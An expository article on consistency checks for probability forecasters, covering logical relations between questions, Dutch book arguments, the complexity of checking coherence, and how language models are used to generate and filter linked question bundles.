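# Generating logically linked questions automatically to expose inconsistent forecasters

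## What a consistency check is and why forecasters need one

A consistency check tests a forecaster by comparing its answers to logically linked questions. A forecaster here is anything that takes a question about an uncertain event and returns a probability, such as a language model with a search engine, an election model or a person. Suppose it gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election and gives the Republicans 60% too. These probabilities add up to 120%, which is impossible because both parties can't win, so the mistake is clear long before the vote. Researchers now use language models and templates (fixed instructions or patterns) to write thousands of linked questions, and they use search algorithms to look for the ones on which a forecaster contradicts itself.

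### Why forecasts are hard to grade

Graders usually evaluate a forecaster by waiting until the outcomes are known and then computing the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. The grader therefore needs many questions and has to wait for all of them to resolve. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this can take months or years. Forecasts about 2040 can't be graded this way in time to help anyone making a decision now.

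Most researchers therefore backtest, asking about events that have already resolved as if the date were earlier. Answers leak into such tests in ways that are easy to overlook. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could include it only because the answer was already no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of a question set that Danny Halawi and colleagues built in 2024 needed no forecasting for much the same reason. Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 returned pages on US politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021.

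The answer may also be in the model's training data. The usual safeguard is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and to suspect memorization if it does better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran the same kind of early-versus-late comparison on five flagship models, but used only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. The comparison still flagged four of the five models. Models legitimately know more about the months near their cutoff, and the comparison cannot distinguish that knowledge from leakage.

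Even a small leak can also improve a forecaster's score a lot. Suppose a model with no leaked information gives a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If a partly memorized news report moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, a drop three quarters as large as full memorization would produce. A tester can estimate the leak and correct for it using an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training data certainly lack the answers, so Zhang and Stadie don't conclude that backtests are worthless. But the correction requires a suitable reference model, and a corrected backtest still covers only questions about the past.

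For many tasks, a tester could ask an expert to judge a model's answer instead of checking it against the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, start from the observation that this stops working once the model is better than the expert. Their clearest case is chess, where people can see which engine won but can't say whether its evaluation of a particular position halfway through the game was right.

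Forecasting has more or less reached that point. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Other comparisons are more favourable to AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI systems about level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems had taken first, second and fifth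 place in the summer Metaculus Cup. Conditional questions (if A happens, how likely is B?) are probably an exception. Experts who spoke to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

So a good human forecast is no longer much use for grading a model's forecast, because when the two differ, nobody knows which to believe until the event is over.

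Testers also can't assume that a skilled forecaster is consistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that had web search and was built on GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. The sum of its probabilities for an event and the event's complement differed from 1 by about 0.2, measured as root mean squared error. De Neufville's (2026) claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%" is therefore too generous to at least this system.

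### Relation and condition

Fluri and colleagues, and after them Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, define a check as a pair of rules, one about the questions and one about the forecasts. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions, and let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to question x. A consistency check is a relation R together with a condition S such that

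R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

If the questions stand in relation R, the forecasts must satisfy condition S. A set of questions related in this way is a bundle (a "tuple" in the papers). Typical relations are negation, paraphrase and conjunction. A person can confirm R by reading the questions, without knowing the future, and can check whether the forecasts satisfy S by arithmetic.

The condition has to hold in every possible future. If exactly one of two events must happen, their outcomes, written as 1 for the event that happens and 0 for the other, always add up to 1. Their averages over the possible futures, taken with the same weights, therefore also add up to 1. Coherent probabilities are such averages, so the two forecasts must add up to 1.

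Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster that gives 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?". These probabilities sum to 1.2, but they should sum to 1, or to slightly less if there is a chance that nobody is elected. At least one forecast is therefore wrong, but we can't tell which from the pair alone. The right numbers might be 0.5 and 0.5, in which case only the second forecast is wrong, or 0.3 and 0.7, in which case only the first is. They might also be 0.1 and 0.9, in which case both are wrong.

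A tester can detect a violation with simple arithmetic, but needs some evidence about which forecast deserves more trust to correct it well. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate who is forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so its probability can't be higher. Changing both forecasts to their average, 45%, makes them consistent. If the true values are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it worse.

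Real forecasters are also noisy. An election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard it for that. In practice, forecasts count as a violation only if they break the condition by more than a stated tolerance. For the negation check, they set the tolerance at about the inconsistency of a forecaster whose probabilities for the two main parties in a presidential election add up to 110%.

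### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the standard account of why a total of 1.2 is wrong, and it also covers less obvious cases. It treats each forecast as the price of a bet. A forecaster that gives an event probability q should consider q times 100 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens, so it should be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

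Now a bettor sells the Trump forecaster one ticket on each question, for 50 and 70 dollars.

| In dollars | Trump wins | Someone else wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor receives for the two tickets | 120 | 120 |
| Bettor pays out on "Trump wins" | 100 | 0 |
| Bettor pays out on "someone else wins" | 0 | 100 |
| Bettor's profit | 20 | 20 |

The bettor makes 20 dollars whoever wins. If the forecasts had been 0.5 and 0.3, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 80 dollars and collected 100. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set exists whenever the prices break the axioms of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

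Together, the two results make betting a test of consistency. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at a model's stated probabilities. A profit of zero means the forecasts fit some probability distribution, and a larger profit means a worse contradiction. The test requires no outcomes, so they could apply it to stock returns ten years ahead.

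Philosophers have disputed what the argument proves about rational belief. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a sure loss on paper need not be an actual loss, because the forecaster can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bettor. Alan Hájek has added that the same incoherent prices offer a sure gain to whoever takes the other side, so one could equally argue that people ought to be incoherent. These objections matter less for testing, because Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only as a measurement, and nobody can trade against the forecasts they collected.

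One remaining objection is that a violation is weak evidence of bad judgement if the link between the questions takes a long proof to establish. Someone who can't tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may reasonably give it 50%, although the axioms require 100%. Testers mostly avoid this problem by using only links that a reader can verify at a glance.

### Soundness before completeness

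A method for finding bugs is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it misses no errors. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, so they mainly use "hard" rules, which hold without exception, and accept that they will find fewer bugs. One such rule is that the forecast record time for the 100 metres can't rise from one year to the next, because a record can only improve. A looser rule, such as that the leader in the polls should usually get more than 50%, would flag more forecasts, but a person would have to sort the real mistakes from the defensible forecasts.

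A failed consistency check does not always prove that the forecaster made an error. One chess check requires an engine's evaluation of a position to stay the same after the engine plays its own recommended move. The evaluation may legitimately drift a little, because uncertainty shrinks as the game nears its end, so the check allows small differences. This tolerance reduces false alarms but lets some real errors go undetected. Badly written questions can also cause false alarms. If a language model writes a "negation" that leaves out one possible outcome, the reported contradiction may be the question writer's fault.

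Consistency checks cannot fully validate a forecaster, for two reasons. First, a single counterexample shows that a forecaster is inconsistent, but proving that none exists is hard for most consistency rules, and in practice testers check only a sample of questions. Second, a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts fit a probability distribution, so no set of questions about those stocks would reveal an inconsistency.

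### From software testing to forecasters

Programmers met the same difficulty decades earlier. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way of knowing the right output, and many programs don't have one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed building new test cases from old ones whose output had looked correct, then checking whether the outputs were consistent with each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. Nobody can easily confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. They planted a bug in such a program and ran it from point c to point a. It returned a distance of 34, which would be hard to recognise as wrong in a large network. Comparing that with the result from a to c exposed the bug.

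A base question is an ordinary forecasting question from which the tester builds linked ones. It corresponds to the original test case in metamorphic testing. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of this kind of testing, but they focus on tasks where the right answer is beyond human knowledge, whereas for most software it can be found with enough effort.

Their 2023 paper applied the idea to chess engines, legal judgements, and the forecasts of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, Paleka and colleagues automated question writing, extended the forecasting checks to ten relations, measured violations of all of them on a common scale, and released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran these checks on a small model before and after training it to forecast.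 In September 2026 Andrews and Sarkar introduced a single measure, in place of separate checks, that covers everything logic implies about a fixed set of events. They tested it on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Two months later Yuan and colleagues trained a second model to read the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts and reconcile them, which made the forecasts more accurate and more consistent.

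### The procedure

The papers differ in their details but follow much the same steps in the same order. An example from Fluri and colleagues can illustrate each step: a team that wins the football World Cup must have survived the group stage.

1. The tester chooses a relation and works out the condition that it places on the forecasts. Here the first event implies the second, so the forecast for surviving the group stage can't be lower than the forecast for winning.
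2. The tester collects base questions, such as "Will Argentina win the next World Cup?", from forecasting platforms or news articles, or has a language model write them.
3. A template turns each base question, or a pair of related ones, into a bundle. In this case it adds "Will Argentina survive the group stage of the next World Cup?".
4. A verifier, which is a language model or a person, rejects bundles whose questions lack the intended relation, for example because the two questions refer to different tournaments.
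5. The tester puts each question to the forecaster separately, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another.
6. The tester computes the size of the violation and compares it with the tolerance. Forecasts of 50% for winning and 45% for surviving the group stage break the condition by five points.
7. The tester moves on to more bundles, either drawing them without regard to earlier results (random search) or using those results to pick bundles likely to produce a larger violation (adversarial search), and records the yield, the share of tested bundles that show a violation above a stated size.

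## Choosing which logical relations to test

Each relation exposes some mistakes and misses others. Paleka and colleagues use the first ten relations in the table below, from negation to expected evidence. Fluri and colleagues add Bayes' rule and monotonicity over time, and Yuan and colleagues add partitions and nested thresholds.

P, Q and R stand for events, and F again stands for the forecaster's probability. "Q given P" is the question of how likely Q is if P happens. If P doesn't happen, the question has no answer and any bet on it is called off.

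| Relation | Questions in the bundle | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, the same event in other words | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which P implies | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And | P; Q; P and Q | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | P; Q; P or Q | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
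| And-or | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Conditional | P; Q given P; P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |
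| Bayes' rule | P; Q; P given Q; Q given P | F(P given Q) × F(Q) = F(Q given P) × F(P) |
| Monotonicity over time | One quantity at successive dates | The forecasts never fall (or, for some quantities, never rise) |
| Partition | Events of which exactly one must happen | The forecasts add up to 1 |
| Nested thresholds | A chain of events, each implying the next | The forecasts never fall along the chain |

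Most of these conditions come from counting cases. If P has a 60% chance and Q has a 70% chance, the two must overlap in at least 30% of cases, because together they would otherwise fill more than 100%. They can't overlap in more than 60%, since P happens in only 60% of cases. The "but" relation splits "P or Q" into two parts that can't overlap, P and Q without P. Expected evidence requires today's forecast for P to equal the average of the forecasts one would give after learning that Q did or didn't happen, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

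### What each relation exposes

One of Fluri and colleagues' negation bundles pairs the question of whether women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 with the question of whether they will hold half or fewer. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. A forecaster that misreads the second question as a repeat of the first might answer 10% to both, and the total of 20% would reveal the error. If the forecaster had given the first event a 50% chance, the same misreading would have produced 50% twice, and the test would have missed it because the total is correct.

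Paraphrase bundles contain differently worded questions about the same event, such as the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports falling below 50% by 2035. They test only sensitivity to wording, so a forecaster that gives the same wrong answer to every version passes.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate consequence with two questions about a meningococcal epidemic in 2025. One defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks, and the other as more than 10. Any outbreak that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, so a consistent forecaster can't give the looser one a lower probability. Nested thresholds extend this to longer chains, such as a candidate winning by at least 5%, winning by at least 1%, and winning at all.

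These relations expose only forecasts that are in the wrong order. A forecaster that ignores the threshold and gives 40% at every level passes. People have a milder form of this fault, called scope insensitivity, in which their estimates change too little with the size of the outcome.

Monotonicity over time has the same weakness. Unlike the other relations, it is tested with forecasts of quantities instead of probabilities. Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 series of questions, some about records and others about running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. One series asks what the men's 100-metre record will be by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A forecaster who repeated today's record for all five years would satisfy the condition, however implausible the forecast.

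The "and" relation needs two base questions. In one of Paleka and colleagues' bundles, the first is whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028. The second is whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy by then, and the compound question is whether both will happen. The same two base questions can be used for the other compound relations. For "or", the compound question would be whether at least one will happen, and for "but", it would be whether Canada will act and the United States won't.

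People get such questions wrong too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and on average gave a higher probability. The added detail made the story more plausible even though it made the event less likely. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, whereas a consistency check puts both to the same forecaster.

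Some conditional relations are poor tests of whether a forecaster understands how events depend on each other. A Bayes' rule bundle from Fluri and colleagues contains questions about whether the Republicans would win the US presidency in 2024, whether they would win the popular vote, and how likely each is given the other. Suppose a forecaster ignores every "given that" clause and always gives 50% to the presidency and 40% to the popular vote. Both sides of Bayes' rule then come to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the forecaster passes, although the two events are closely linked. It would also pass the expected evidence check, because the average of 50% and 50% is 50%.

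The conditional relation can catch this forecaster because it adds a question about both events happening. If the forecaster sensibly answers 38% to that question, the product of 20% is far too low. Bayes' rule follows from applying the conditional relation twice, once from each event, but a forecaster can satisfy Bayes' rule and still break the conditional relation. Including the compound question therefore makes the test stricter, if the tester can write one.

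How closely the events are related also matters. In one expected-evidence bundle from Paleka and colleagues, the forecaster estimates the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, with and without a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives after the 2026 midterms. Control of the House probably has little effect on that revenue, so a forecaster that ignored the condition would be roughly right. Passing this bundle is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can handle conditions.

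Human forecasters already answer questions in this form. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a feature that lets users link two questions on the platform, a "parent" and a "child", and forecast the child for each outcome of the parent. These two forecasts, together with separate forecasts for the parent and the child, are the four numbers needed for the expected evidence check, so a tester could run it on people without writing any new questions.

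Partitions expose a forecaster that overrates each possibility when it considers them one at a time. In an election, the possibilities might be that a candidate wins by at least 5%, wins by less than 5%, or doesn't win. A forecaster that gave each a 40% chance would have a total of 120% instead of 100%. In Yuan and colleagues' tests of a GPT-5.1 forecaster, the totals for partitions into three or more events differed from 1 by about 0.47 (root mean square), more than twice the error for an event and its complement. Part of that gap is expected, because adding more forecasts together also adds more errors.

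### Trying the relations on a forecaster that knows nothing

A tester can judge a set of relations by checking how many of them a worthless forecaster passes. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that assigns 50% to every question passes negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It passes seven of their ten relations in total. The table also shows a forecaster that always assigns 0.

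| Relation | Always 0.5 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1: pass | 0 + 0 ≠ 1: fail |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5: pass | pass |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5: pass | pass |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5: pass | pass |
| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1: pass | pass |
| And-or | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5: pass | pass |
| But | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5: fail | pass |
| Conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5: fail | pass |
| Chained conditional | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5: fail | pass |
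| Expected evidence | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5: pass | pass |

A bettor can exploit the conditional failure by first spending 25 dollars on half a ticket for P. If P happens, the half-ticket pays 50 dollars, which buys a full ticket on "Q given P" that pays 100 dollars if Q also happens. The bettor has then bought a 100-dollar payout on "P and Q" for 25 dollars, and can sell the same payout back to the forecaster for 50.

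A forecaster that always answers 0 does even better on the ten relations, failing only negation. No constant answer passes all ten, because negation requires it to be 0.5 and "but" requires it to be 0. Without negation, the forecaster that always answers 0 would pass every check, unless the tester used partitions instead. Partitions into three or more events expose both constant forecasters, since the answers should add up to 1, but three answers of 0.5 add up to 1.5 and three answers of 0 add up to 0.

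Yuan and colleagues note that language models tend to hedge towards 50%. A test made up mostly of paraphrases, negations and simple implications would do little to expose this habit, because answering 50% to every question satisfies all three relations. This is a good reason to include "but" and the conditional relations. The conditional relations were also among those that best tracked accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' experiments.

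### Equalities and inequalities

Paraphrase, negation and "but" require equality, while consequence, "and" and "or" allow a range. If the forecasts for P and Q are both 50%, any forecast from 0 to 50% for "P and Q" is acceptable. If they are 95% and 90%, it must be between 85% and 90%. Inequalities therefore constrain the forecaster least when it is most unsure about the separate events.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to P, 70% to Q, 35% to "P and Q" and 75% to "P or Q". These forecasts pass the "and" check, which allows 30% to 60%, and the "or" check, which allows 70% to 100%. But they fail the and-or relation, which requires the two compound forecasts to add up to 130%, because they add up to only 110%. If the forecaster had said 80% for "and" and 50% for "or", the total would have been right, but both forecasts would have been outside their allowed ranges. The and-or relation and the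 two range checks therefore catch different errors, and a tester who has collected the four forecasts can apply all three conditions without asking for more.

Ordinary noise almost always breaks an equality, so the result depends heavily on the tolerance. An inequality needs a tolerance only near the edge of its range. With the same tolerance for every relation, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, violated paraphrase, an equality, on 56% of Paleka and colleagues' prediction-market bundles and consequence, an inequality, on 27%. The model could have been equally noisy on both, since the consequence check misses noise when the two forecasts are far apart in the right order, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it understood implication better than rewording.

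Inequalities are still useful because their violations are easy to explain. A failed and-or check takes some arithmetic to understand, and any of the four forecasts may have caused it.

### One base question or several

A tester can build negation, paraphrase and consequence bundles from a single base question. The other relations in Paleka and colleagues' set combine two base questions, or three for the chained conditional. Their 242 verified prediction-market questions allow 242 negations, but 29,161 pairs and more than 2.3 million triples. Most of those combinations would join unrelated events, so the tester has to choose related questions before writing the compound one.

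Compound questions also test whether the forecaster knows how two events are related, which rewording a single question can't do. But a conditional question can't serve as the condition for another question, because "P given (Q given R)" has no meaning in standard probability theory. A tester who feeds existing conditional questions back into the templates can therefore produce bundles that have no correct answer.

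Yuan and colleagues start from one question and have a language model write related ones. How often this works depends on the relation. For 1,587 test questions, the model proposed 1,581 complements and 1,587 nested chains, but only 404 partitions into three or more events. A second check by a language model left 1,580 complements, 1,562 chains and 369 partitions. Partitions are a demanding test, but using them alone would leave more than three quarters of the questions untested.

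Paleka and colleagues also tried building bundles around a single question. A language model wrote related questions, and every bundle included the original as either P or Q. This gives each forecast its own inconsistency score, which a researcher can later compare with that forecast's Brier score. This design is better for identifying which forecasts to distrust, but bundles drawn from a large pool are enough for comparing whole forecasters.

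They suggest one further relation that uses two base questions but needs no compound event. The tester asks for the probability of each event and then, separately, which of the two is more likely. The event chosen as more likely should be the one given the higher probability. This would work even for unrelated events, although it tests only whether the forecaster ranks them consistently.

### Why small bundles cannot settle coherence

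A set of forecasts is coherent if some probability distribution fits all of them at once. Passing every small check doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of three events, A, B and C, and 0% to each pair happening together. No distribution fits these forecasts, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to 150%. But the forecaster passes every pairwise "and" check, because 0% is within the allowed range of 0% to 50%. If the forecaster also gives 100% to "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", they pass every "or" and and-or check too. With suitable answers to the remaining questions, they can pass all ten relations on these events.

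Yet the forecasts can't all be right. If no two of the events can happen together, their probabilities can add up to at most 100%, and here they add up to 150%. A bettor can profit by selling the forecaster, for $50 each, tickets that pay $100 if a given event happens. The bettor also takes a $100 ticket on each pair of events happening together, which is free because the forecaster gives each pair a probability of zero.

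| Events that happen | Received for the three tickets | Paid out on them | Collected on pairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| One | 150 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Two | 150 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| All three | 150 | 300 | 300 | 150 |

The bettor makes at least 50 dollars whatever happens, but only by combining bets from all three pairs.

The small relations would be enough if the tester could apply them to every compound question. In this example, the tester could treat "A or B" as a single event and pair it with C, and the forecasts of 100% and 50% would then require exactly 50% for the conjunction. But that conjunction is the same event as "A and C, or B and C", which can't exceed 0% because the forecasts for "A and C" and "B and C" are both 0%. A forecaster that satisfied negation, paraphrase and "but" on every compound of its events would be coherent. However, the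 number of compounds grows too quickly to test them all. Three events have 256 compounds that differ in meaning, and ten unrelated events have 2¹⁰²⁴.

Looking for the distribution directly is usually better. Each of n events either happens or doesn't, which gives up to 2ⁿ possible outcomes. The tester looks for non-negative weights for these outcomes that add up to 1, with each event's forecast equal to the total weight of the outcomes in which it happens. The example has eight outcomes, and the zero forecasts for the pairs rule out the four in which two or more events happen. The remaining outcomes are "none", "only A", "only B" and "only C". The last three each need a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to at least 1.5 instead of 1.

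Checking forecasts for plain events and their "and" and "or" combinations for consistency is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve well at moderate sizes. The unknowns are weights, one for each combination of the events happening or not happening. A conditional question can be included by multiplying its forecast by the total weight of the combinations in which its condition holds. The problem becomes difficult with many events, because the number of weights grows from 1,024 for ten events to more than a billion for thirty.

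No fast method is likely to check consistency for every set of questions. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied the problem in a form proposed by Nils Nilsson. The input is a list of clauses, each joining events or their negations with "or", and a probability for each clause. The task is to decide whether any probability distribution fits them all. If every stated probability is 1, the task becomes ordinary satisfiability, which is deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all its cases would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

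The probabilistic version is therefore at least as hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the probabilistic version remains NP-complete even when no clause joins more than two events, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. The three-event example has this form, since giving 0% to "A and B" is the same as giving 100% to "not A or not B". So restricting a test to questions about single events and pairs doesn't make overall coherence easy to decide.

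These results concern the worst case, which testers can often avoid by choosing events whose logical relations rule out most outcomes. A chain of ten nested thresholds has only 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024, and a partition into ten events has ten. Yuan and colleagues' groups contain about seven questions on average, few enough to check as a whole with a measure like Andrews and Sarkar's. For hundreds of loosely connected questions about politics and technology, a complete check may be infeasible. In that case, the tester has to sample small bundles, which can miss contradictions spread across several of them.

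## Writing and verifying the linked questions

Badly written questions cause false alarms, so producing bundles in bulk means discarding many questions. Paleka and colleagues describe the whole process in detail. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for nearly every step, and checked its work mostly with more calls to the same model.

### Collecting base questions

Each base question has a title, a body with the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer) and a resolution date. Paleka and colleagues took some from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market. They started with more than 500 questions that were due to resolve between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and did so. Of these, 242 passed a check by GPT-4o that the title matched the body, the criteria were clear and the question concerned real events.

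They also generated questions from news articles, which took more steps.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles from July and August 2024 | 1,019 |
| Articles that GPT-4o judged suitable | 744 |
| Draft questions | 832 |
| Questions that passed validation | 221 |
| Questions after adding variants | 4,763 |
| Questions with a usable answer | 2,621 |

Questions based on news articles tend to have the answer yes, because most reported events did happen. To correct this bias, the researchers had GPT-4o create variants by changing one or two elements of each question, for example turning one about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look up the answers. They dropped questions that it couldn't resolve or where its answer contradicted the article, and estimated its error rate at below 5%. The answers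 are needed only to compare forecasters' consistency with their accuracy.

Mistakes in a question also carry over to its variants. One published question is whether India will report a successful winter crop of wheat and rapeseed. Its body first requires yields at or above the five-year average, but then requires production at least 5% above that average, so the answer is unclear if the harvest is 2% above average. The variant about Pakistan has the same contradiction.

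For the long-range set, GPT-4o wrote questions without using any article. It produced each title from six example questions, a category and tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA". The researchers then removed near-duplicates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Without this step, a template might join two copies of the same question, and popular topics would count several times. GPT-4o then added a body and a resolution date to each remaining title.

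The prompt gave GPT-4o a current date of 1 October 2024, so that it wouldn't ask about events already decided, and a target date of 1 January 2028. One of the questions it wrote asks whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before then. Of 1,000 such questions, 900 passed verification, and Paleka and colleagues used these to build 3,000 bundles, 300 for each of the ten relations. Nobody knew the outcomes when the set was released, so a model that had seen the questions in training couldn't have memorized the answers. A developer could still train a model to pass these bundles, and the researchers suggest keeping part of any similar set secret.

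People had a small part in this process. The researchers reviewed sample questions and used their corrections to improve the prompts. One question about facial recognition in the United Kingdom accepted reports from three major news organizations, "e.g." the BBC, the Guardian or Reuters. The reviewer replaced these open-ended examples with a fixed list of six outlets.

More recent question generators still depend on heavy filtering. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, generates a large set of questions and discards most of the weak ones. It estimates that about 4% of the questions it keeps are unverifiable or ambiguous (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 8.4%). Combinations of questions are flawed more often. If 4% of base questions are flawed, about 8% of pairs and 12% of triples contain at least one flawed question.

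### Choosing which questions to combine

A set of 1,000 base questions contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The number of possible bundles is larger because some relations depend on the order of the questions. "Q given P" differs from "P given Q", so each pair yields two conditional bundles. Each triple yields six chained conditionals, which makes nearly a billion chained conditionals in total.

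Most combinations of base questions would be strange. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, they drew 2,000 combinations for each relation that needs more than one base question, had a language model score how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and kept the 200 with the highest scores. From 1,000 base questions, a sample of 2,000 covers 0.4% of the possible pairs, or one in 83,000 of the possible triples.

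Following the scoring prompt, the model first lists reasons why someone might care about the combination, then scores it from 0 to 10. In the prompt's two examples, a Trump victory in 2024 belongs with US growth above 3.5% in 2025, because the election might affect the economy, but not with a new men's deadlift record.

This filter makes the questions more like those people ask. A very odd question may confuse a forecaster, and a violation would then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary questions. Related events also make the conditional checks harder to pass. The filter still let through some weakly related pairs, such as the one that joins space-industry revenue to control of the House of Representatives.

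But forecasts about unrelated events must be coherent too, and the filter removes most of the bundles that would test this. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of two unrelated events, 30% to the second given the first, and 25% to both happening. The conditional relation requires 9% for both (30% of 30%), so the forecasts are badly inconsistent, but a tester who discards unrelated pairs won't detect this.

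The filter may also discard pairs whose connection isn't obvious, because a language model that fails to detect the connection will probably give the pair a low score. A forecaster built on a similar model is likely to miss the same connection, so the discarded pairs could include some of its worst errors. A tester could measure this effect by running a few hundred random pairs alongside the filtered ones and comparing the violation rates.

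### ForecastBench's combination questions

The benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) releases new questions every two weeks. In its original form, half of each set of 1,000 were "combination questions", each joining two ordinary questions from the same source, such as Metaculus or a database of stock prices. The question bank then held 6,435 questions, enough for about 6.2 million pairs from the same source.

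The researchers wanted to test whether forecasters understand how events depend on each other, and expected some events to be more strongly connected than others. For example, whether the S&P 500 stock index reaches a record high depends a lot on whether the United States enters a recession, but probably not at all on whether Spain wins the next men's World Cup.

For each pair, a forecaster had to give four probabilities: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. It also forecast the two original questions separately. These six forecasts allow several consistency checks. Exactly one of the four combinations must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The probabilities for "both" and "only the first" must also add up to the separate forecast for the first event. A tester could therefore measure consistency without writing any new questions. Human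 forecasters can't serve as a comparison, because Karger and colleagues left combination questions out of the human survey to save the experts' time.

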